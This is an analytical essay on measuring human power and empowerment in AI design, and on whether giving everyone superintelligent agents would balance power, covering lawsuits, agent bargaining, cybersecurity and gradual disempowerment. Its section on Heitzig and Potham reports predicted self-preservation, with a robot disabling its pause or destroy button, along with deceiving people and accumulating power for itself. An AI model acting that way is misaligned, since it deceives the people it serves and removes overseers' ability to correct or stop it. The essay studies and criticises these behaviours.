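In *Empowerment* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that nearly any animal or robot would benefit from increasing. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and they argued that each helps by providing more options. Similarly, players of the board game Othello tend to do better when they have more available moves.

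They defined empowerment as the maximum information an agent's actions can transmit to its later perceptions. Suppose a person can press one of four switches, each of which lights a different lamp. The lit lamp shows which switch the person pressed, so the person has two bits of empowerment. If all four switches light the same lamp, the person has none. Two reliable switches give one bit, but if each lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, they give about 0.53 bits.

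This improves on counting actions, because those with the same result no longer count separately. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the agent must also be able to sense its control. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive any effect, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon might notice it.

Empowerment does not depend on whether an ability is useful, however. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it sees. This ability increases the animal's empowerment whether or not it helps the animal do anything. Sen's objection therefore applies to empowerment too.

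### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham wanted a measure more closely tied to getting what one wants. They published a first version as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and a revised one as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). In both, an AI system, which they call a robot, has a list of possible human goals and a model of how each person would act if they had a given goal. The robot doesn't try to find out which goals people actually have.

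A goal is a set of situations that someone might want, such as "the door is open". For each goal, the robot estimates C, the person's chance of attaining it, discounted for delay. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step and the person has an 80 per cent chance of attaining the goal in exactly three steps, C is 0.8 × 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.78. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what other people will probably do.

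The person's individual power is then

I = log<sub>2</sub> (sum of C<sup>ζ</sup> over all possible goals).

The parameter ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The table, which counts only the goals named and ignores delay, shows why ζ matters.

| What the person can attain | Power if ζ were 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each for certain | 2 bits | 2 bits |
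| Two goals, each for certain | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two goals, each 90 per cent of the time | 0.85 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Four goals, each at even odds | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the last row, the four squared chances add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The row could describe someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, each with its own pair of outcomes. With ζ at 1, that person would have as much power as someone who can pick either of two outcomes for certain, which seems wrong.

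Heitzig and Potham also require the list to include at least one goal that the present situation already satisfies, so nobody's power can fall below zero. Adding one such goal would raise the score for the two certain goals to 1.58 bits and the score for the four uncertain ones to 1 bit, so the two certain goals would still score higher.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. All goals count equally, and a goal that the person can't attain adds nothing. Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The power from unrelated choices adds up, so someone who can choose among four dinners (2 bits) and eight films (3 bits) has 5 bits of power, which corresponds to 32 combinations. These axioms and some more technical requirements determine the formula except for the value of ζ.

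Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry. A person who can pick any of four outcomes has 2 bits. If chance picks the outcome whatever the person does, each goal has a C of 1/4, the squares add up to 1/4, and the person has −2 bits (again counting only those four goals). They interpret this as nature having all the power.

Squaring also gives more weight to improving chances that are already high, which many people would not want. An experimental treatment that raises a patient's chance of recovery from 10 to 20 per cent adds 0.03 to the sum. A better timetable that raises the chance of catching a particular train from 90 to 95 per cent adds about 0.09, three times as much. All goals count equally, so the greater importance of recovering makes no difference.

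### Adding people together

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log<sub>2</sub> (sum of 2<sup>−ξI</sup> over all people).

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. When ξ is 1, each person adds a penalty of 2<sup>−I</sup>, which halves with every bit of power they gain. Two people with 3 bits each have penalties of 1/8 each, which add up to 1/4, or 2<sup>−2</sup>, so they score 2. If one person has 10 bits and the other has 1, the penalties are 1/1024 and 1/2, and they score just under 1. The second pair scores lower even though its average power is higher, at 5.5 bits rather than 3.

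This follows from the axioms, which require that everyone counts alike, that taking power from a more powerful person and giving the same amount to a less powerful one raises the score, and that adding an all-powerful person doesn't change it. The 2025 version required ξ to be at least 1, while the 2026 version relaxes this greatly and allows any positive number. The ranking flips when ξ falls below about 0.46. With ξ at 0.1, for example, the equal pair scores −0.70 and the unequal pair −0.52.

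The score also falls whenever a population grows. Adding a third person with 3 bits to the equal pair would lower the score from 2 to about 1.4, although nobody has lost any power. So we can't use the score to compare countries of different sizes without adjusting it. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to raise problems of population ethics, much as theories of welfare do.

The robot is guided by a long-term score, L, which combines P across future moments, with penalties for power that varies over time and for uncertainty about how things will turn out. The robot pursues L "softly", usually choosing higher-scoring actions but sometimes others. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and a robot that maximised L might sacrifice whatever was missing.

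### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from a green square. The person wanted to reach the square but couldn't open the door, and the robot didn't know which square the person wanted. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The grid had only one person in it, so the simulation could not test how the robot would treat people whose interests conflicted.

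The other results come from mathematical analysis of simple cases or, for some behaviours, from informal argument. In one case, a robot decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. An AI system that maximised empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense would offer as many as possible. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the best number is about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how accurately the person chooses. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the best number is 19, which gives the person 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, the person would pick the right one only 17 per cent of the time and have 1.5 bits.

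Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but a person with 19 options would still choose wrongly 47 per cent of the time. With five options, they would choose wrongly 17 per cent of the time, but their power would be only 1.8 bits. Making the set of options less confusing requires a larger ζ.

The robot would also check some orders before obeying them. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, C for the person's goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, C rises to 0.96. Asking twice would lower it slightly, because of the delay and the chance that the person fails to confirm a correct order. (The 2025 version gave the best number of confirmations as two for the same error rate and discount, but the 2026 formula gives one.)

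It would also make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons and always following the labels, because people can plan better when they know how a machine will respond. When dividing money between two people, it would usually give them equal shares.

A much less welcome prediction is that the robot might mislead people about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, if two fishermen would each limit their catch when they expected the other to do the same, the robot could falsely tell each of them that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts.

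The robot might also shift power between people in a way that greatly reduces their combined power. In the example with 10 bits and 1 bit, cutting the first person to 3 bits and raising the second to 2 would increase the score from 1.0 to 1.4, although their combined power would fall from 11 bits to 5. The robot could also shift power from one period to another, or gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand.

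Finally, the robot might resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either one. It usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It leaves the pause button working unless pauses would reduce people's power too much. In their numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits. If there is also a real chance that the person would destroy it, the robot leaves only the pause button working, and only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

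The true limit may be far stricter, because the proof behind that example seems to use a milder penalty than the formula for L. Under that formula, with both inequality parameters set to 1, each lost bit doubles the penalty. A working pause button gives the person one extra bit, which halves the penalty while the robot is running. But while the robot is paused, the person has 91 bits instead of 100, and the penalty is 512 times as large. By this calculation, the robot would disable the button if it expected to be paused more than about one step in a thousand. With either penalty, a more helpful robot has a stronger reason to keep running.

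Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that effects like these are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power as the measure defines it. This defence would be convincing if the measure captured everything that matters about power, but Heitzig and Potham don't think it does, which is why they made the robot pursue the score softly.

### Helping one person at another's expense

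An AI system that serves only one person has no reason to protect anyone else's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how often such a system unintentionally harms a bystander.

Yang and colleagues simulated a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander, an AI assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square and got a new one after reaching it. The assistant was trained either to increase the user's empowerment, roughly as Klyubin and colleagues define it, or to work out the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counted as disempowered if it had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

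| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders, and their goal mattered much more than their capability. The difference between the goals could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is very large in the last. Yang and colleagues think the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander as an obstacle and froze them. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

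Some assistants harmed the bystander by getting in the way. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the target for the rest of the run. Others failed to help. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user.

This last case shows a problem with the comparison. An assistant that moves boxes at random may free a trapped bystander by accident, so one that leaves the boxes alone counts as disempowering the bystander. But the bystander would be just as trapped with no assistant. The percentages therefore include failures to rescue as well as real interference. They also come from layouts with boxes deliberately placed around the user, so they don't show how often assistants would harm bystanders in a real office or hospital.

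Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in a separate set of 110 layouts. An assistant working only for the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more targets, but the user reached fewer.

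A simple sum still allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. Suppose an action would raise the user from 3 bits to 5 and lower the bystander from 2 bits to 1. The sum would rise from 5 to 6, so the assistant would take the action. Heitzig and Potham's score, with ξ set to 1, would fall from 1.4 to 0.9, so their robot would usually avoid the action. Nobody has yet tested their measure in these layouts, and the measure couldn't remove the conflict when one side can win only if the other loses.

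### Which goals count

The robot doesn't have to know what people want, but somebody has to list what they might want. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure if it divides some goals more finely than others. For example, if a list has 16 separate goals for the colour of a car but only two for an operation (having it or not having it), someone who can choose any of the colours gets 4 bits, while a patient who is free to decide about the operation gets 1 bit.

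The same problem would affect anyone who used the measure to judge a personal AI agent. Suppose a researcher lists ten health goals and ten business goals, and a person has a 20 per cent chance of attaining each. An agent then doubles the chances for the business goals only. Counting just the listed goals, with ζ at 2, the agent adds about 1.3 bits to the person's measured power. If the researcher had listed thirty business goals, the same agent would add 1.7 bits. An agent that doubled every chance would add exactly 2 bits whichever goals were listed.

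Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But then the result depends on what the robot's model distinguishes. If the model records the colour of a car but not whether its owner is in pain, the owner's pain makes no difference to the score. They also suggest that the robot could learn which goals people are likely to have and give those more weight. This might answer part of Sen's objection, but the robot would then have to predict what people want, which the original design avoids.

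### Who decides what people are capable of

Because C depends on how people would act, the robot also needs a model of their abilities. In the menu example, it would offer 19 options to someone with a β of 3 but only about 6 to someone with a β of 2. If it underestimated a person, it would offer too few options and might never see that they could have handled more. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking", and call for independent testers to look for such failures.

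The 2025 model assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This isn't meant to be fully realistic. Heitzig and Potham chose the assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make promises. That may be sensible when designing a robot, but a researcher measuring how much power people have would need to find out what they actually expect.

### How much inequality matters

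The choice of ξ determines how well the measure protects the person with the least power. Heitzig and Potham proved that when ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for taking away the other's last bit. They connect this with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

With three people, the protection disappears. If one of them falls from 1 bit to none and the other two rise from 1 bit to 3, the total penalty falls from 1.5 to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the score improves. The score never improves when one person loses their last bit and up to 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 others, who start with 1 bit each, gain power. To extend that protection to gains by eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. At that value, the score would depend almost entirely on the least powerful people, and enormous gains for nearly everyone else would barely change it.

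## If everyone has a superintelligent lawyer: contests, misuse and collective outcomes

When one person's gain in power is another's loss, Heitzig and Potham's formula has to weigh the two. Zuckerberg expects a balance to emerge by itself, as long as everyone has a superintelligence. Meta's essay supports this with three thought experiments:

- If a single person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money.
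- If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost any computer system. If everyone had one, it would help repair every system, and all of them would be more secure than today.
- If only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others. If everyone had it, more people could create new things and prosperity would spread.

All three examples are meant to show that an ability that is dangerous when only one person has it is safe when everyone does, but they involve different kinds of contest. A lawsuit has two similar sides and a judge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do different jobs. Businesses compete for customers, who can gain whichever business wins.

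### Two lawyers and a judge

Suppose two sides go to court with lawyers of strength a and b, and the first side's chance of winning is a/(a + b). Economists use this formula as a simple model of lobbying, lawsuits and other contests.

| Your lawyer's strength | Your opponent's | Your chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |

The first three rows support Zuckerberg. A lawyer ten times as strong gives you a huge advantage if only you have one, but the advantage disappears when your opponent gets one too. In the last row, your lawyer is ten times as good as before, but you are still more likely to lose because your opponent's lawyer improved even more. You might have gained a lot of power to do other things, such as write a will, but you have lost relative power, which is your strength compared with others in the same contest.

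We can include the merits by multiplying each lawyer's strength by the quality of their case. Suppose a tenant has a case three times as good as her landlord's, but his lawyer is ten times as strong as hers. Her chance of winning is 3/(3 + 10), or 23 per cent. With equal lawyers it rises to 75 per cent, whether both are mediocre or both are brilliant. So with equal tools the outcome depends on the merits, as Zuckerberg says, but in this model the tenant gains because the lawyers are equal, not because they are superintelligent.

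His example is most convincing where one side has no help at all. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that more than 70 per cent of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond. Many of these suits have no merit and responding is not complicated, so even a modest AI agent could change the result. The main obstacle may be legal, because American states allow only lawyers to practise law, and it isn't clear whether an AI tool that gives legal advice breaks these rules.

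Where both sides already have lawyers, cheaper legal work might not make lawsuits cheaper. Suppose two companies are fighting over $100,000, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work they buy. If one spends $25,000, the other does best by spending $25,000 too. Spending $10,000 more would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 58 per cent, which is worth only about $8,300. Spending $10,000 less would cut its chance to 37.5 per cent, an expected loss of $12,500. These sums don't depend on the price of legal work, so if AI made the work ten times cheaper, both companies would still spend $25,000. Each would buy ten times as much work and still have a 50 per cent chance of winning.

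Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents became digital. Searching them got much easier, but there were far more of them, and lawyers could demand or hand over huge quantities to drive up the other side's costs. One association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchange more than a thousand pages for every page they show at trial. The evidence on how digitisation affected total costs is thin, but lawsuits of this kind certainly did not become cheap.

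### More lawsuits, similar results

People have already begun to use AI as a lawyer, though not a superintelligent one. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than four million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11 per cent for two decades, but had reached 16.8 per cent by the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran an AI-text detector on a sample of complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit), including some written by lawyers. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

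Both sides now file more. In the first 180 days, the average number of entries in the court's record rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in cases where someone represented themselves, and from 18.2 to 22.5 where both sides had lawyers. The results hardly changed. Of the cases that ended within 180 days, people without lawyers won outright in fewer than 1 per cent both before and after AI tools spread, and judges dismissed about 60 per cent before and 63 per cent after.

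That looks like the third row of the table, where both sides get stronger and the odds stay the same. But the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so many more people may have got something from going to court. The gain from AI might therefore be large if we count the people who could bring a case and reach a settlement, even though the odds in each case seem to have changed little.

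Shah and Levy don't claim that AI caused the increase, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* stresses that their data can't prove it. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to separate AI from other causes by comparing these cases with petitions from prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, which strengthens the case that AI was a cause but doesn't prove it.

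Better-looking documents also don't guarantee better results. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints that people without lawyers wrote without a standard form. Complaints that showed signs of AI drafting contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of these complaints, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. AI may have made the complaints worse, or it may have encouraged people with weaker cases to sue.

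Extra lawsuits can also shift power between the sides without making the result fairer. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that one law firm found employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in a year. If a worker can file ten motions almost for free and the employer pays a lawyer to answer each one, the employer may settle even when it is in the right. A company with a strong AI system could put the same pressure on a worker.

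At least for now, human judges have to read all this. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. If the number of judges stays the same, people will wait longer, or judges will delegate more decisions to assistants. Giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer could therefore make justice slower, unless governments hire more judges or people accept decisions made by machines.

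### When agents bargain for people

Agents may bargain for their users much more often than they argue in court. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such bargaining with real people and possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting their users.

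Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged the goods after only one run, in which every agent used Opus. The agents in that run, one of which bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

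People with the stronger agent did better, completing about two more deals each on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12, so these differences are large. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer.

These figures fit the contest formula well. If only the seller switches from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If only the buyer switches, it falls by $2.45. If both switch and the two effects add up, the price rises by 23 cents, so the upgrades almost cancel out. The buyer and seller might still both benefit if stronger agents find more deals worth making.

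The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four runs and asked for a ranking. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the run with Opus and 11 the one with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

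This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests. Haiku didn't act against its users' interests, but it was worse at bargaining, and its users had no easy way to tell. They also couldn't make up for it by telling the agent to bargain aggressively, which had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for what people had originally asked for.

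The participants were volunteers from one company who traded mostly cheap things, and Anthropic sells access to the model that won. But simulations with other companies' models have also found gaps between models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains. A buyer using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $824 against a seller using the smaller GPT-5-mini, but $562 when the models were swapped.

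How much a better agent helps may depend on whether it is buying or selling. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated shopping and found that the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the seller used GPT-3.5, an old model, the discounts that the best and worst buying agents got differed by only 2.6 percentage points. If this held in real shops, giving everyone an agent would help the shops more than the shoppers. But *Project Deal* found that a better agent helped buyers and sellers about equally, so the difference may come from the simulation or from the use of older models.

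Today's agents also bargain in ways that a shrewd person wouldn't. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), one agent in each pair sometimes had information that the other lacked. Game theory predicts that the better-informed agent will get more of the gains from a deal, but with all five models tested, that agent got less. When both agents used Claude Opus 4.7 and only the seller was well informed, the buyer took about 70 per cent of the gains. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side cared about but often failed to use this, and that sellers made concessions without getting anything in return.

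These gaps may therefore not carry over to superintelligent agents, which by definition would be far better at strategy. The gaps could shrink if every agent approached perfect play. They could also grow, since a stronger agent would know how to use everything it learned about a weaker one.

### Ten bakeries

Of these thought experiments, business competition is the one in which giving everyone more capability helps most. Suppose ten bakeries share a town's customers equally. If one becomes ten times as good at attracting them, the formula gives it 10/19 of the market, or 53 per cent. If all ten improve that much, each has 10 per cent again and none has gained relative power, but the town is better off because its bread is better or cheaper. This is roughly what Zuckerberg predicts.

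How much the bakers and customers gain also depends on who owns the things that remain scarce. If all ten bakeries need a shop on the main street, the landlord can raise the rent and take much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues found something similar among law firms. In 2025 the revenue of the largest American firms grew by 13 per cent, although the hours their lawyers billed barely changed. Cheaper alternatives should push prices down, but they may also draw away the clients who care most about price. The firm can then charge more to those who stay because they want judgement or a reputation they can't get elsewhere.

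Work had begun moving to cheaper firms long before generative AI, so AI explains at most part of this. Zhang and colleagues also work for an AI company, micro1, though the revenue figures don't depend on its products. A superintelligence might eventually supply the judgement too, but it could not give everyone the same shop on the main street.

### Attack and defence

In cybersecurity, equal improvement by attackers and defenders can make systems less secure before it makes them more secure. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders have the same chance, p, of finding each one, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed. Each flaw gives them a p(1 − p) chance of getting in.

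If p is 0.1 per cent, the attackers have about a 10 per cent chance of getting in, because neither side finds much. If better tools raise p to 1 per cent for both sides, the chance is 63 per cent, and at 50 per cent a break-in is almost certain. But if p reaches 99.9 per cent, the chance falls back to about 10 per cent, because the defenders miss so little. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), arguing that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

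Zuckerberg mostly describes the later stage. He expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", and if it does, he is probably right that wide access will leave us safer. The danger is in the transition before then, and we don't know how long that would last.

A head start for defenders would help. If they find 99 per cent of the flaws while attackers still find only 10 per cent, the attackers' chance is again about 10 per cent. AI companies have begun to give defenders this head start. Platformer reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected defenders, and that Anthropic had run a similar programme with its Mythos model. Zuckerberg wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. He also accepts that the government might have the most advanced systems to itself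 for a while, a modest exception to giving everyone superintelligence.

After a flaw is found, defenders still have to install a repair. Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the repair because it has to test its equipment and schedule a shutdown. The hospital is safe because it finishes first. If AI makes the attackers ten times as fast, they need six days. The hospital's AI could write the repair instantly, but if the testing and the shutdown still take 30 days, attackers have 24 days to get in.

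Zuckerberg's other reply is that defenders will have more computing power, so they can get more intelligence out of the same models. That may be true in total, but attackers can choose their target. Suppose 1,000 small firms have 10 units of computing power each and a criminal gang has 100. Together, the firms have a hundred times as much as the gang, but the gang has ten times as much as any one firm. Sharing repairs largely solves this when all the firms use the same software, because one repair protects them all. It helps much less when each firm has its own badly configured network.

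### When one user is enough

The cybersecurity case assumes that a defence exists and that people can put it in place in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies for which this isn't true. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Luckily, real ones need rare materials and large industrial plants.

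With such a technology, Zuckerberg's comparison reverses. Suppose one person in a hundred million would use it to kill as many people as possible. If we gave it to one randomly chosen person, the chance of disaster would be one in a hundred million. If we gave it to all eight billion people, about 80 would use it that way, and the rest could not counter them without a defence that worked against nearly every attempt.

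In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls such inventions "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple methods that an individual or small group could use to do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. An AI system that did exactly what its user wanted wouldn't protect against a user who wanted a catastrophe. Nielsen doesn't argue for this in detail, which he says would take far longer than the rest of his essay. The claim is hard to test because anyone who could describe such a recipe convincingly would have good reason to keep quiet.

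Nielsen also notes that a recipe's danger depends on what else exists when someone finds it. A disease that would devastate one population might do little harm to another that is already immune. So a superintelligence could make a discovery much less dangerous by producing defences first. That supports Zuckerberg's hope that faster science will protect us, but only if someone steers the science towards defence, and giving everyone the ability at once doesn't do that.

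Bostrom proposes much better preventive policing and much stronger global governance, though he recognises that both could be abused. Surveillance good enough to stop 80 people among eight billion would have to watch nearly everyone, which would take away much of the individual power that Zuckerberg wants to protect. People may accept that loss if they expect a black ball soon, but not if they think one is very unlikely.

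The only randomised trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology found no clear effect (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted standard tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

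The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The trial suggests that a lack of practical skill was a serious obstacle in 2025, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's view that physical things are easier to control than knowledge. It provides little evidence about superintelligence, because it used mid-2025 models, and none about how AI affects people who already have the skills.

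### Losing power without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people could also lose power without any misuse and with perfectly loyal agents. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that depends on soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines do the work, generate the state's revenue and fight its wars, these reasons weaken, even if the laws don't change.

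This result can come about even if nobody wants it. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents can save $10 a week by letting an agent take over some work that used to involve other people. Each time someone does so, the town's institutions depend on people slightly less, which costs every resident 2 cents a week. When all 1,000 have delegated, each saves $10 a week but loses $20. Nobody goes back, because anyone who did would give up $10 to recover 2 cents. A business that went back might not survive, because its competitors would have lower costs.

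Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could spend more on lobbying, governments that no longer need taxpayers might listen to the companies, and culture made mostly by machines could make the change seem normal. American debt courts show how people can gradually leave an institution even without superintelligence. Curl and colleagues report that some courts, overwhelmed by cheap lawsuits, have delegated cases to assistants or run "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence.

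Zuckerberg wants people to balance one another, but this safeguard doesn't address the problem well, because 1,000 equally powerful residents can all lose power to institutions that no longer need any of them. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* makes the related point that competing interests can lead to arms races and collusion as well as balance, and that democratic checks work because people designed constitutions, courts and rules to make them work.

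One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would still own property and have votes, so they could be powerful without being useful. Many pensioners live comfortably on savings and keep their political influence without working. But their governments still depend on other people's work. Governments funded mostly by oil depend less on their people's work, and many of them largely ignore voters, though Norway shows that this can be avoided when strong institutions exist before the oil money arrives.

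### Cheaper bargains

A more hopeful reply is that loyal agents could help people escape traps like the one in the town. Each resident's agent could explain where the trend was leading and negotiate an agreement with the other 999 agents to keep certain jobs for people. Everyone would give up $10 a week to avoid losing $20. Getting 1,000 people to negotiate such a deal would be very hard today, but agents could do it overnight.

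This builds on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, applied it to personal agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). In the village split over a bypass through a wood, with 200 people on each side, suppose the bypass is worth $3,000 to each supporter and losing the wood would cost each opponent $2,000. If each supporter pays $2,500 and each opponent receives $2,500, everyone is $500 better off, and the village gains $200,000 in total. Negotiating isn't worthwhile if it takes $600 worth of each person's time, or $240,000 in total, but it would cost only $2,000 if agents could do it for $5 a person.

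The agents would still have to find out what people really want. Opponents have a reason to exaggerate how much they love the wood, and supporters to play down how much they need the road. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, in general no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Making the agents on both sides more intelligent doesn't remove this problem, because it also makes them better at bluffing.

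Today's agents may reach agreement more often because they are poor strategists. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, they made a deal in at least 97.5 per cent of cases, even when one or both of them lacked information. An agent that gives too much away costs its owner money, but it rarely lets a good deal fall through. That could change if companies compete to sell the toughest negotiator, because each customer would gain from an agent that bluffed. The village might then fail to reach its bargain.

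Payments also favour people who have money. An opponent who loves the wood but has no savings can't outbid a supporter who slightly prefers a faster drive, so the result depends heavily on whether the law lets the opponents refuse. An agreement also needs someone to enforce it. If ten residents of the town secretly went back to delegating while the other 990 kept their promise, each of the ten would save $10 a week, and the 990 would need a court or a government that still listened to them.

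## What studies of AI users show about gains and losses of power

People already use AI systems to write programs, get business advice and draft messages to their partners, so researchers can check whether using AI gives people more power. No current system meets the stronger definitions of superintelligence, such as Bostrom's or Google DeepMind's, so the results are more useful for learning how to measure individual power than for predicting how a superintelligence would affect it.

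### More software, the same number of users

Programmers took up AI early, and they leave detailed public records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

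| What they counted | Amount after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions ready to use) | 1.3 times |

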